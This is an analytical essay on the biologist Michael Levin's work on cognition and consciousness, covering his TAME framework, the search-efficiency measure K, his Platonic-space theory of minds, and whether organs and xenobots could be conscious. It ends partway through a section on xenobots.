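# Michael Levin on cognition, consciousness and the hard problem

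## How Levin tests cognition and why he leaves consciousness open

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University. He studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, which he treats as problem-solving of the same general kind as animal behaviour. He took degrees in computer science and biology before a doctorate at Harvard. According to the biography for his talk *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life*, he has published more than 430 peer-reviewed papers, some in philosophy of mind.

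Anyone who finds minds in unusual places has to face the hard problem of consciousness, which David Chalmers named in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He began with what he called the easy problems, which are to explain how a system tells stimuli apart, combines information, reports its own states and controls its behaviour. He thought these might take a century or two to solve, but everyone knows that a solution would specify a mechanism that performs the function in question. Experience is harder to explain because, even after we have explained every function, it still makes sense to ask why performing those functions feels like anything.

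Chalmers compared this with genetics. Someone who accepts the full account of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but still asks why DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". But it is no such mistake to accept a full account of how the brain sorts wavelengths of light and still ask why red looks like anything at all. He applied the point to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory that brain oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might well explain how the brain binds colour and shape into one object, but that would leave open why anyone experiences the object.

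Levin accepts the division between the easy and hard problems of consciousness and works mostly on the easy ones. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) sets out a framework, TAME, for detecting and comparing minds in unfamiliar systems. Its glossary defines cognition as everything a Self does in "gathering, processing, and acting on information" to act adaptively and stay intact. A Self is a system that, as a whole, owns memories and preferences and pursues goals that none of its parts has. Levin uses "consciousness" to mean a Self's first-person experience, which is whatever makes a person's own toothache different to them from someone else's toothache or any description of one.

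Levin then adds, in the entry on consciousness, that he does not necessarily mean reflective self-consciousness, only "basal sentience", which he describes as a loop of sensing, processing and responding. This is awkward because an engineer can describe such a loop completely without mentioning experience, so if the loop were the definition, the hard problem would become an easy one. Chalmers had complained about other scientists substituting an easy problem for the hard one in this way. Levin's argument about what observers can know depends on the toothache definition, so the rest of this section uses that one.

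### Testing for goals

Levin treats the claim that a tissue is trying to become a face as a testable hypothesis rather than a metaphor. The experimenter first picks a space of possible states, which may be ordinary three-dimensional space or a space of body shapes, gene activity or physiological conditions. The experimenter then guesses which state the system works to reach, puts an obstacle in the way and watches whether the system gets there by another route. Levin takes this criterion from William James, for whom intelligence meant reaching the same goal by different means.

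His group's "Picasso tadpoles" are an example of this method. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move into new positions. If each organ travelled a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole with a scrambled face would become a frog with a scrambled face. The researchers made such tadpoles, and most grew into largely normal frogs. The organs moved along paths they never take in normal development, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in roughly the right places. This is strong evidence against fixed movements and for some process that corrects errors relative to a target.

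The method also helps avoid crediting systems with goals they don't have. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), the host asked whether one could credit a bacterium with the goal of creating human civilisation, since bacteria played a part in that history. Levin suggested imagining that bacteria were blocked from becoming more complex. If they looked for ways around the block, that would support crediting them with the goal, but it would not if they carried on as before as long as their metabolic needs were met. He thought the experiment was possible in principle but far too expensive.

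Once a system appears to have a goal, Levin asks what it takes to change its behaviour. He arranges systems along a "spectrum of persuadability". Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its hardware. A thermostat needs only a new setpoint, a dog will learn from rewards, and a human being may change course because of an argument. Further along the spectrum, the persuader needs to know less about the mechanism. People trained dogs and horses for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience. Levin places a system wherever the corresponding tools give the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. This test can lower an estimate of a system's cognition as well as raise it. Levin does not say that a thermos knows anything, because thermodynamics predicts its behaviour at least as well as any theory of what it knows.

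Levin's best case for treating tissue as more than a clockwork mechanism comes from planarian flatworms. Each piece of a cut planarian regrows what it lacks, and a pattern of voltages across the tissue helps determine how many heads the cells build. Researchers altered that pattern with a drug that carries ions across cell membranes. The treated worms still had one head and looked normal, but when they were cut, their pieces grew two heads, and kept doing so in later rounds of cutting, with no change to the genome. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin called the ability to find, read and rewrite a stored goal the ultimate evidence that a goal-directed model is right. The experiment is good evidence that the tissue has a setpoint, but a thermostat has one too. Training tissue with rewards and punishments to grow a chosen shape would go further, but in 2022 this was still a prediction his laboratory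 was testing.

Levin builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. In this approach, claims about a system's cognition describe which tools work on it for a given observer, and later experiments may revise those claims.

Levin also compares systems by their cognitive light cones. A system's cognitive light cone is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. It does not include how far the system can sense, so the James Webb telescope does not gain large goals by detecting light from enormous distances. In Levin's examples, a bacterium cares about sugar within 10 or 20 micrometres, remembers perhaps the last 20 minutes and predicts perhaps the next five. A dog can care about what happens within a few hundred yards, but never about what will happen two towns over in three weeks. A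 human can worry about financial markets after their own death. These figures are illustrations, and measuring a real light cone would require barrier experiments at each scale.

The idea is still useful in biology. Single cells regulate their own acidity and metabolism. Cells that share signals through gap junctions, small channels directly connecting neighbouring cells, can together rebuild a salamander's limb and stop when it is finished. Levin describes cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell loses those connections, its light cone shrinks, and it treats the rest of the body as outside environment. He cites experiments in which managing the cells' electrical connections suppressed tumours that strong cancer-causing mutations would otherwise have produced.

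Levin thinks it is a mistake to ask where on these scales real cognition begins. Evolution never produced parents without cognition whose offspring suddenly had it, and an embryo does not acquire preferences all at once. Engineers can also build intermediate cases that don't occur in nature. A human brain driving an assistive device might be 95% human and 5% machine, a robot carrying cultured human brain cells might be the opposite, and every mixture in between is possible. Levin therefore takes a continuum as his null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it, and asks anyone who believes in a sharp line to say which bodily change produces it.

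Capacities can still change abruptly across a smooth series of bodies, however, just as water warms gradually but boils at a threshold. Levin says TAME could accommodate the discovery of sharp transitions, so his argument only shifts the burden of proof to those who claim that one exists. That seems fair for cognition, because experimenters can check whether learning by association appears abruptly in some series of systems. He extends the same presumption to consciousness, where it is harder to justify because nobody knows what outside measurement would reveal a jump in experience.

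### Intelligence as search efficiency

Barrier experiments can show that a system finds its way to a goal, but they provide no common unit for how well it does so. Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed one. They describe a problem by the states a system can occupy, the moves open to it, the moves that physical constraints forbid, the value of each state to the system, and the number of steps it can look ahead. Within such a problem, they define intelligence as search efficiency, K:

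K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average amount of resources needed to reach the goal by making permitted moves at random, and τ_agent is the average amount the actual system uses. A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance. Each increase of 1 in K means the search uses a tenth of the resources.

Their simplest case is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls up a gradient of a chemical signal. A randomly wandering cell spreads out at a rate, D, of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, and the time it needs to cover a distance L is roughly L²/D. Covering ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, would therefore take it 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin use a figure of about 100 seconds for an amoeba that follows the gradient. The wandering cell takes 150 to 200 times as long, which puts K between 2.18 and 2.30.

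The authors point out that another standard formula for the random walk, L²/2D, halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The 100 seconds also looks optimistic, because elsewhere in the same paper they have the amoeba push out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. Even if each protrusion carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take about 500 seconds, and K would fall to roughly 1.5 or 1.6. The amoeba would still beat chance by a factor of 30 to 40.

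Much larger values of K deserve more suspicion. When planarians sit in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels, most lose their heads within three days, and by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K here at about 21. They assume that the worm needs the right combination of ten genes out of some 2,700 that respond to barium, and that a blind search would have to try every combination. The search would be far shorter if many combinations worked. It would also be shorter if the cells reused a response to some familiar stress, a possibility Levin had raised in 2022. They call their estimate conservative, which is hard to accept while nobody knows how many solutions exist.

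Another limit is that K is informative about intelligence only alongside the barrier tests, which show what a system does when the direct route is blocked. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than one moving at random would, but nobody needs to credit it with a goal.

None of these repairs would make the formula measure experience. Suppose two amoebae follow the same path, using the same time and energy, but one feels something as it moves and the other feels nothing. Both have the same τ_agent, the same τ_blind and the same K. Perhaps feeling helps an amoeba steer, so that the one that feels arrives sooner and has a higher K. But K would rise only because the trip was shorter, and a better sensor could shorten it just as much without any feeling. The measurements therefore don't settle how far consciousness accompanies the features they track, and Chis-Ciure and Levin say that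 they make no claims about consciousness. They add that, to whatever extent it does accompany those features, scientists should take seriously its possible presence outside brains.

### Why outside evidence stops short

In the 2022 paper Levin writes that he remains sceptical about saying "anything definitive about consciousness per se" from a third-person perspective. He thinks observers can study its correlates, such as brain activity, behaviour and spoken reports. Each of us can directly match these signs with experience only in our own case, and must infer what others experience. This is the problem of other minds, which Levin extends to the parts of a single brain. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain, after which one half can usually speak and the other cannot. The speaking half has no direct access to what, if anything, the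 silent half feels.

Levin applies the same doubt to his own views. TAME includes some tentative views about where consciousness occurs, which he concedes many people will find unappealing. He defends them by saying that he sees no rigorous way to show that any rival view is better, which is a modest defence because it applies equally to every rival.

One passage of the paper fits poorly with this. Levin calls general anaesthesia the one major functional tool for studying consciousness itself, as opposed to its correlates. Anaesthetics block gap junctions, and during an operation the patient's individual cells stay healthy while the larger Self disappears, then returns when the drug wears off. But we think experience stops in a surgical patient largely because of what patients report afterwards. Gap-junction blockers also work on plants and on *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, where an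 observer sees only that responses cease. Anaesthesia seems to provide another correlate of consciousness, though an unusually useful one.

If measurement from outside cannot reach another system's experience, one might try to get inside. Levin argues that this is physically possible, to a degree, because every Self consists of parts and two Selves can share some. In a figure of the 2022 paper he lays out five arrangements that lead from ordinary observation to an ordinary brain:

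- A scientist measures another subject's physical states and infers what is going on in that subject's mind.
- Electrodes record the first subject's neural activity and feed it into a device that delivers it to the scientist's own senses.
- Parts of two brains grow together in the embryo. Levin says that researchers could readily do this in animals today, and that the only barrier is ethical.
- A single brain has two hemispheres, which have to communicate to produce one "me", and which a surgeon can separate.
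- Any brain is a collection of cells, each of which belongs to its neighbours' external environment.

Levin concludes from this series that the gulf between the first-person and third-person perspectives is itself a continuum. He adds that when a scientist couples closely with another mind, the two form a new Self with its own composite cognition, so the scientist does not remain the same person observing the other's experience. First-hand data about another's consciousness would change the person who takes them in, whereas a chemist can read an instrument and remain more or less the same. He thinks this sets consciousness apart from other scientific subjects.

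The experiment may have a more serious problem than Levin acknowledges. If the scientist connects to the other subject's brain through the sensory device and has a vivid new sensation, that sensation belongs to the scientist. A camera connected through a similar device could also produce vivid sensations, and nobody would conclude that the camera had been seeing things all along. So the experiment gives the same positive result whether or not the source of the signal was conscious.

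Fusing the brains connects them more closely but doesn't remove the difficulty. The merged subject knows what it feels now, and it might recall a pain from one of the original brains before the fusion. Yet the memory trace behind that recollection could have come from tissue that registered damage and felt nothing. Levin's last two arrangements support this. Every normal person is already a fusion of two hemispheres and billions of cells, but nobody learns from this what the right hemisphere would feel by itself, or whether a single neuron feels anything.

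The best reply on Levin's behalf is that a person could merge slowly, adding a few connections at a time while staying recognisably the same, and notice whether experience grew smoothly or jumped. Levin suggests something close to this when he imagines patients with radical brain–computer interfaces who convince themselves, "and perhaps others", that their consciousness has changed in kind. The patient might have good grounds for believing this, but others would have only the patient's report, which is third-person evidence again. Even the patient would have learned only about a change in their own experience, and still wouldn't know what, if anything, the added part experienced before the merger.

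Merging might be more informative when nobody doubts that both parties are conscious. Two people who joined their brains and later separated could compare what each remembered, and that could count as evidence about how their experiences had differed. With a piece of liver or a colony of cells, it is unclear whether there was any experience before the merger, and the merged subject could not tell whether it had inherited an experience or the merger had created it.

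## From a continuum of consciousness to minds as non-physical patterns

Levin has doubts about outside evidence of consciousness, but he has still said where he thinks it occurs and what it might be. He has suspected for years that it is widespread, while his account of what it is has changed much more. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper that rejected dualism, the view that mind is something in addition to the physical world, but by 2026 he was defending a model he called dualist.

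### Physical mechanisms with goals

In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) asked biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones", in the words of the essay's standfirst. They wrote that we are "all just physical mechanisms", made of smaller mechanisms that obey physics and chemistry (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). They took care not to call simple systems conscious, according to *The beginnings of purpose*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2020). On this view, a cell can pursue a goal without feeling anything. It is hard to know how much of this was Levin's own metaphysics, since Dennett had argued for decades that no hard problem remains once science has solved the easy problems.

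A year later, in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021) said much more about experience while staying within physics. They described the hard problem as "a set of intuitions to be overcome" and asked what a given system is aware of and how its awareness drives its cognition, rather than why anything has experience. They defined consciousness as the capacity to have any experience, however basic, and hypothesized that all living systems have it. Their main reason was that neurons and brains introduced no fundamentally new molecular or electrical mechanisms. They saw no biological dividing line below which organisms clearly experience nothing.

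The formal part of the paper starts with two physical systems, A and B, which could be a cell and its surroundings. The authors assume that the combined system is finite, which limits its energy and resolution, and that A and B are not entangled, so that each has a state of its own. They can then write the interaction, seen from either side, as

H_AB = β k_B T Σ α_i M_i

Each M_i is in effect a yes/no measurement that one system makes on the other, and α_i is the share of the interaction that goes to that measurement. T is temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and β, which is at least the natural logarithm of 2, sets the energy needed to record a result. An organism can therefore respond only to differences it has some way of measuring, and it uses energy to record each result it keeps. Fields and colleagues use this to treat the bacterial stress response, which helps a cell manage its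 resources, as an early form of self-representation.

But the equation fits any two finite, unentangled systems, including a pebble and the stream it lies in, so it cannot single out living things as conscious. An experimenter can test whether a bacterium responds to a difference in its surroundings. The paper also asks whether the bacterium experiences that difference, and the equation does not help answer this. The paper predicts that detailed studies of simple organisms will weaken the intuitions behind the hard problem. They may, but such studies describe mechanisms, and Chalmers had already granted that science would find those.

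### A scale that may have no zero

The 2021 paper addressed only whether a system experiences anything at all. In TAME, the 2022 framework, Levin treated consciousness as a matter of degree. He tied it to cognitive processes that use energy to reach goals, in any space where a system can pursue them. Cells building an organ would then have some consciousness, though very little. An ordinary person would be "a patchwork of many diverse consciousnesses", of which usually only one can talk. That one thinks it is the body's sole owner because it has so little access to the others.

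Levin also suggested that the scale might have no zero. He thought a minimal agent would need some freedom from local forces and some ability to pursue a goal, and that even single particles have a trace of both. Quantum physics leaves some of what a particle does undetermined. Physicists can also calculate its path between two points by finding a route for which a quantity called the action is stationary, often a minimum, which makes it look as if the particle were aiming for its destination.

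This is weak evidence for goals. In ordinary mechanics, Newton's laws predict the same path one instant at a time without using a destination, so adding a goal does not improve the prediction. Levin denied that a thermos knows anything for the same reason. A particle also fails his barrier test, because it does not look for another way round when something blocks it. An undetermined event may simply be random. Levin left open whether the scale reaches zero or only gets very close, and the physics of particles gives little reason to think it stops short of zero.

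Panpsychism is the view that some form of mind exists throughout nature. Levin contrasted TAME with "other panpsychist views", implying that it is one of them. He rejected the idea that mind is present regardless of how a thing is put together. In TAME, a system's capacity for consciousness depends on its causal structure and on how it regulates itself. Biological organisation amplifies the tiny degrees of goal-directedness in particles, but heaping particles together does not add them up, so a rock is no more conscious than its particles and is probably less so. This differs less from other panpsychist views than it may seem, since many panpsychists also regard a rock as a heap with no mind of its own. Levin's more distinctive claim is that biologists can take apart and rebuild the organisation that amplifies goal-directedness.

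He did not think TAME depended on these speculations. He described it as compatible with several views of consciousness, and said its experiments would remain useful whether or not one accepted his speculations.

### From mathematics to minds

In February 2025 Levin posted a preprint of *Ingressing Minds*, which he called a sketch of a framework. In the published version (Levin, 2026), he argues that newly engineered organisms point towards "non-physicalist models of mind". He proposes that some patterns on the same spectrum as mathematical truths are kinds of minds, and that minds relate to bodies as mathematical facts relate to physics. He adds that such patterns are not limited to living things.

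*A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin's note for a consciousness conference, extends the argument to experience. Levin argues that mathematical truths shape physical events without being physical, that the space containing them may also contain active patterns, and that minds are such patterns. In his account, these patterns take effect in bodies, a process he calls ingression, and consciousness is their view into the physical world.

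He begins by arguing that anyone who keeps asking why, starting anywhere in physics or biology, ends up "in the math department". One of his examples is Feigenbaum's constant. As the flow through a dripping tap increases, the period of the drip pattern can double again and again, and the extra flow needed for each new doubling shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.669. The same number appears in many unrelated systems, and changing the strength of gravity would not alter it. Nobody chose the value of e, the base of natural logarithms, either. Mathematicians who start with little more than the empty set and a rule for producing the next number eventually arrive at that value and cannot change it.

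It does not follow that numbers exist in a realm of their own. People invented chess, but its rules determine whether a given position is a forced win, and players have to discover the answer. Mathematics could be similar, with rules that people abstracted from regularities in nature, which would also help explain why it applies to nature so well. Levin acknowledges other views of mathematics and says only that Platonism makes the most sense to him. That position is respectable and many mathematicians share it, but the rest of his argument depends on it.

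### Whether explaining something is causing it

Philosophers usually think abstract objects have no effects. The number 17, for example, has no location or energy and never collides with anything. Levin replies that this objection relies on a billiard-ball picture of causation, and he offers two alternative definitions. Under the one he prefers, A causes B if and only if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. Under the other, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if and only if changing A would have changed B. Levin thinks patterns in Platonic space satisfy both.

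Periodical cicadas are a counterexample to the explanation-based definition. They emerge every 13 or 17 years, and one proposed reason is that prime-numbered cycles seldom coincide with those of predators. A 17-year cicada would meet a predator that peaks every four years only once in 68 years, whereas a 16-year cicada could meet it at every emergence. If this is right, the fact that 17 is prime may well be the most insightful explanation of the cycle, which would make it a cause under Levin's definition. But it was predators that acted on the cicadas, by eating those with other cycles. Arithmetic only explains why the survivors had prime-numbered cycles.

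Levin accepts that his definition depends on the observer and calls this a feature. This is odd when applied to consciousness, because whether someone's pain made them cry out would depend on which explanation an observer found most insightful, and a physiologist might prefer one about nerves.

Pearl's definition does not depend on the observer in this way, but mathematical truths have trouble meeting it because nobody can change whether 17 is prime. Levin's argument began from the fact that no change to physics could alter such truths, but this also means that an experimenter has nothing to vary. Breeding cicadas with a 16-year cycle would change the insects without changing any fact about 17. Some philosophers have tried to work out what would follow if 17 were not prime, but on the standard account every statement of the form "if 17 were not prime, then X" is trivially true.

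Levin also appeals to software. He says that an algorithm is not a physical thing, yet it controls how electrons flow through a computer, and that anyone who denied that algorithms have effects would never get a job at a software company. He is right that programmers need to think about algorithms, but a physicalist can agree. When programmers fix a bug, they change a physical copy of the program, stored as charges or magnetic states, and the machine then behaves differently.

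These definitions matter because dualists face the interaction problem: how could something non-physical move a physical body? Levin answers that we have known of such interaction since Pythagoras, in the relation between mathematical truths and physics. If mathematical truths can shape physical events without exerting a force, perhaps minds can too.

The comparison does show that non-physical influence need not involve pushing on matter. But mathematical truths hold everywhere and always, while a decision to raise an arm makes a difference at one place and time. Levin accounts for this difference by treating the body as an interface that helps determine which patterns come through. Suppose two bodies match atom for atom in identical surroundings. If they must host the same patterns, the physical facts settle what both bodies will do, apart from chance, and it is unclear what the patterns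 add besides an explanation. If they could host different patterns and behave differently as a result, physics is missing something that experiments ought to reveal.

Levin seems to lean towards the first option, because he thinks significant patterns can enter even deterministic algorithms, where each step follows from the one before. If so, his patterns influence the world only in the sense that primeness influences cicadas, which doesn't explain how a person's thoughts move their hand.

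### From static patterns to active ones

Most Platonists think of mathematical objects as unchanging. In *Platonic space brief argument and research agenda*, Levin says that he uses Plato's name only to stay close to the mathematicians' view, and that he does not believe the forms are permanent. He argues that if we stop assuming every pattern is static, we can suppose that some are active and differ in competence. He borrows a scale from a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who classified behaviour from passive up to purposeful and predictive.

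His evidence comes from engineered organisms such as xenobots, which are small constructs of frog cells that move on their own. Evolution never selected xenobots for their overall shape or behaviour, so he looks for another source of both. He takes their behaviour to suggest that some patterns in the space are behavioural policies and goal states.

A policy does not have to be "active". It is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a rule can be as static as a triangle. The equation for a pendulum, for example, describes motion without itself moving. So even if Platonic space contained a policy for every xenobot, nothing in that space would have to act. The frog cells could be doing all the acting, in a way that the policy describes.

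The philosopher Matthew Segall raised a related point with Levin, drawing on Alfred North Whitehead's metaphysics. In Footnotes2Plato's *Dialogue with Michael Levin*, Segall argued that the forms do not change and nobody invents new ones, but different forms become relevant as the physical world develops. This view keeps the fixity that made mathematics a persuasive starting point, which Levin's version puts at risk. We believe in a truth beyond physics partly because the value of e cannot change. A pattern that learns or changes its mind would be very different from e, and the case for e does little to support it.

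Explaining xenobots does not require non-physical patterns either. Evolution can produce general abilities that work in situations no ancestor ever met. The human immune system makes antibodies against molecules that did not exist until chemists made them, because selection favoured a way of searching for antibodies and not just a fixed list of them. Frog cells may likewise have flexible ways of sticking together, moving and correcting errors that still work in a new arrangement. Biologists do not yet know whether this accounts for everything xenobots do, and Levin is right to press them on it.

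Even people who think physical mechanisms are insufficient need not accept Levin's Platonic space. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a form of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. It agrees with Levin that evolutionary history and mechanism cannot explain how xenobots solve new problems, but rejects what it calls his "dualism/platonism". On its account, the organism finds the solution itself because it is a subject exploring a mental space. The same experiments are therefore compatible with at least three metaphysical views.

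### Why a pattern would have a view

Levin proposes that, if active patterns exist and minds are among them, consciousness is "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world". He says that we are the patterns themselves, not bodies that patterns happen to affect. On this view, parents and engineers do not make consciousness but build bodies and machines through which it can enter the physical world.

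*Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space*, Closer To Truth's summary of the theory, presents this as a reframing of the hard problem. Instead of having to explain how matter produces experience, scientists would ask which physical structures let in which experiential patterns. That question is easier only because the theory treats the patterns as experiential before they enter any physical structure.

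A non-physical pattern that amounts to a policy for finding food might be far more competent than the number seven, but one can know the whole policy and still ask why there is anything it is like to be that pattern. Chalmers asked the same question about brains, which, unlike non-physical patterns, can at least be studied with electrodes. Levin's continuum makes the question harder. If minds and numbers lie on one spectrum with no sharp lines, as he expects, then either seven has some faint experience of the world or experience begins somewhere along the spectrum. Levin would have to accept the first, which is very hard to believe, or explain the second.

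His best defence may be to take experience as basic. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and Chalmers suggested in 1995 that experience might be a fundamental feature of the world, like mass or charge. Levin could say that some patterns are points of view and decline to explain this further. But Chalmers also asked for laws connecting experience to physical processes, and such laws are what make a theory of this kind useful. Levin hopes to map the features of bodies onto the patterns that come through them, but so far he has no law specifying which experiences come with which bodies.

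### Explaining human and animal consciousness

In the conference note Levin writes, "I think consciousness goes all the way down", and omits his 2022 hedge about a possible zero. Closer To Truth describes the theory as both dualist and panpsychist, and asks whether the continuum blurs the difference between genuine experience and impressive goal-directed behaviour.

Scientists want to know why a person is conscious when awake and apparently not in dreamless sleep, and why damage to some parts of the brain ends experience while damage to others does not. People born without a cerebellum, for example, are still conscious, even though it normally contains most of the brain's neurons. If cells, organs and perhaps particles all have some experience, the mere presence of experience cannot explain these contrasts.

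Levin's best reply, which draws on TAME, is that organisation explains the character of consciousness in the whole by joining many small agents into a Self with larger goals. He never claimed that the presence of consciousness in the parts explains it. Scientists can study this joining, for instance by interrupting it with anaesthetics. The problem of human consciousness then becomes one of scale and integration, on which laboratories can make progress. His critics still have to say where a sharp line would fall.

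This is a good reply about cognition, but applying it to experience also requires explaining how many small experiences could add up to one large one. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and panpsychists have struggled with it for more than a century. In the note, Levin avoids it by denying that minds form in this way. He compares the body to an ecosystem, with huge numbers of simple patterns, some moderately complex ones and perhaps one on a human scale. On his view, the human mind may need all the others, but it is not made of them.

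Avoiding the difficulty this way makes the human mind harder to study. In Levin's 2022 account, biological organisation amplified a person's consciousness from smaller beginnings, and one could hope to learn how by studying cells. In the ecosystem picture, the human-scale mind is a pattern in its own right, and the body only provides a way for it to appear in the physical world. Studying the body might show why such a mind can appear there, but the character of the mind would come from a space that nobody can inspect. Levin admits that the binding problem, the question of how a brain's many processes yield one unified experience, raises deep questions he cannot yet answer.

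### What the laboratory has to do with it

Levin's talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence* runs about 75 minutes. He spends roughly the first 47 on data, then presents what he calls a "speculative model". His other work also separates the data from the speculation. Biologists can rewrite a flatworm's anatomical goal, or test whether a tissue finds its way around an obstacle, without taking a position on Platonism.

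Levin wants the metaphysics to guide experiments eventually. His group plans to measure the "free lunches" that evolution and engineers receive, meaning useful results that nobody had to build in. Fixing two angles of a triangle, for example, also determines the third. The researchers would compare the effort that goes into a simple program or a biobot with the form and behaviour that come out, and look for a surplus that current models of computation, learning and evolution cannot account for. A large surplus would be an important finding because it would show that those models are incomplete. It would not show whether the biobot felt anything, or settle the dispute between physicalists, who would try to improve the models, and Platonists, who would attribute the surplus to the space of patterns.

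Levin writes in the note that he is not a consciousness researcher and does not make "any strong claims" about consciousness, because it is "not yet tightly impacting our experimental work".

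## Whether organs, xenobots and AI systems could be conscious

Levin's main argument for consciousness outside the brain starts from the problem of other minds and doesn't depend on Platonic space. Nobody observes another person's experience, so our grounds for believing in it must be things we can observe from outside. In his conference note, Levin counts about four such grounds. He thinks they apply equally to the body's other organs, and that we should therefore take seriously the possibility that these organs have some kind or degree of consciousness.

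He lists them for the computer scientist Murray Shanahan in *Discussion with Murray Shanahan 2*:

- Behaviour: other people solve problems, and some outcomes are good or bad for them.
- Mechanism: they have the kind of machinery that underlies cognition in the brain.
- Ancestry: they are our evolutionary relatives.
- Integrated information: they would score well on phi, a measure of how far the causal workings of a whole exceed those of its parts.

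### Applying the four grounds to a liver

Levin's usual example is the liver. It helps hold blood sugar steady through meals and fasts, and if a surgeon removes a large piece, it grows back to roughly its old size, then stops growing. In *Unconventional Selves*, a talk on consciousness, Levin suggests that if we could sense our blood chemistry as directly as we taste food, we would easily see the liver and kidneys as intelligent.

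Judged by mechanism, the liver is also a plausible candidate for consciousness, because its cells have ion channels and gap junctions connect them. Levin told the interview site Thought Economics that he likes to ask neuroscientists what a neuron is. He said they name three or four things neurons do, and he points out that every cell in the body does them.

The other two grounds are weaker. A liver grows from the same fertilised egg as the brain, but so does the rest of the body, including the kneecaps. Nobody has calculated phi for a liver or a whole human brain, because the exact calculation is infeasible for anything so large. Levin's group has worked with much smaller systems. In *Unconventional Selves* he reports that training simulated networks of a few interacting chemicals raised a measure related to phi in many of them. We can't tell from this result whether such networks have a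 trace of experience or the measure tracks something else.

Levin rightly rejects the common objection that people don't feel their liver being conscious, replying that they don't feel him being conscious either. *Gut consciousness*, a paper on whether the gut could have experience, likewise argues that people would not have access to any experiences their gut itself had.

Unconscious processing in the brain is a harder case for Levin. The circuits that adjust our balance solve problems, use ion channels and share our ancestry, yet we are usually unaware of what they do. If a process in the brain can meet most of Levin's criteria without anyone experiencing it, then meeting them is weak evidence that an abdominal organ is conscious.

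In *Conversation with Nic Rouleau, part 2*, Levin says researchers call a process unconscious because the person reports being unaware of it. But the person who speaks is only one possible subject of the experience, and some component of the brain may have had it and been unable to report it. Nicolas Rouleau, a neuroscientist who often works with Levin, adds that patients under anaesthesia might have experiences and fail to store them. As evidence against this, he notes that their heart rate and sweating don't respond to painful stimuli as they normally would.

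We think certain brain mechanisms matter for consciousness largely because researchers compared cases where people reported an experience with cases where they reported none. But if a report of no experience never shows that experience was absent, as this answer implies, those comparisons show only which mechanisms allow people to report. Finding the same mechanisms in a liver would then be little reason to think it feels anything.

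Shanahan has a different objection. He thinks we don't have reasons for treating each other as conscious; we simply do it, and look for reasons only when a strange case makes us hesitate. Levin agrees, and says of his own four grounds that "they don't cross the chasm to first-person experience". He uses them to make people less sure of their intuitions. His argument is therefore a challenge to be consistent, and it works best against someone who is certain that livers feel nothing but relies on the same four grounds to judge that other people are conscious.

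### Taking the brain out of theories of consciousness

In *Brains and Where Else?*, Rouleau and Levin examine popular scientific theories of consciousness to see which features, if any, single out brains as the place where experience happens. They find that most describe remarkably similar operations, and that references to particular brain structures hide the similarity. They conclude that the focus on brains comes more from convention and a lack of imagination than from the theories themselves.

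Global workspace theory, for example, says that many specialised processes run in the brain at once without consciousness. They compete for a workspace with limited capacity, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them, so that a person can remember it, talk about it and plan around it. Neuroscientists usually place the workspace in long-range connections between regions of the cortex, but the theory can be described without the anatomy, as specialised units competing to broadcast information to one another.

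Frog embryos have something a little like this. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, Levin describes giving a few cells that would normally become gut an electrical state that prompts them to build an eye. The altered cells signal their neighbours to join them, while the neighbours signal them to return to a normal voltage. When the altered cells win, the group builds an eye with a lens, retina and optic nerve. The winning signal spreads, but it is used for only one job, whereas the theory's workspace makes the same information available for many uses. The theory doesn't say how much resemblance is enough for consciousness.

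SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) replies to Rouleau and Levin that most of these theories belong to a broader context of neuroscience and biology, and that the theorists never meant them to stand alone. A local computer network could count as a basic global workspace, but a defender of global workspace theory can say that the network lacks a body with sense organs, ways of acting, memory for past events and imagination. But the post also acknowledges that the more background a theorist requires, the fewer systems qualify, and that anyone who wants to include all animals will probably have to include many other systems too.

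A defender therefore has to explain why each item on the list matters. Many animals, for example, would seem to fail a requirement for imagination. Still, Rouleau and Levin's finding doesn't show that the theories are right about livers or computer networks, because a theory that applies equally to a brain and an office network may just be unfinished.

### What xenobots can do

Xenobots, unlike a liver, have no history of selection for what they do. To make one, researchers take future skin cells from a frog embryo, separate them and leave them in a dish. Over about a day the cells gather into a small clump with cilia on its surface, tiny hairs that would normally move mucus along the frog's skin. The clump uses them to swim. Anthrobots form from cells of the adult human trachea, and Levin hopes to use them for repairs inside the body. Researchers do not alter the genome in either case.

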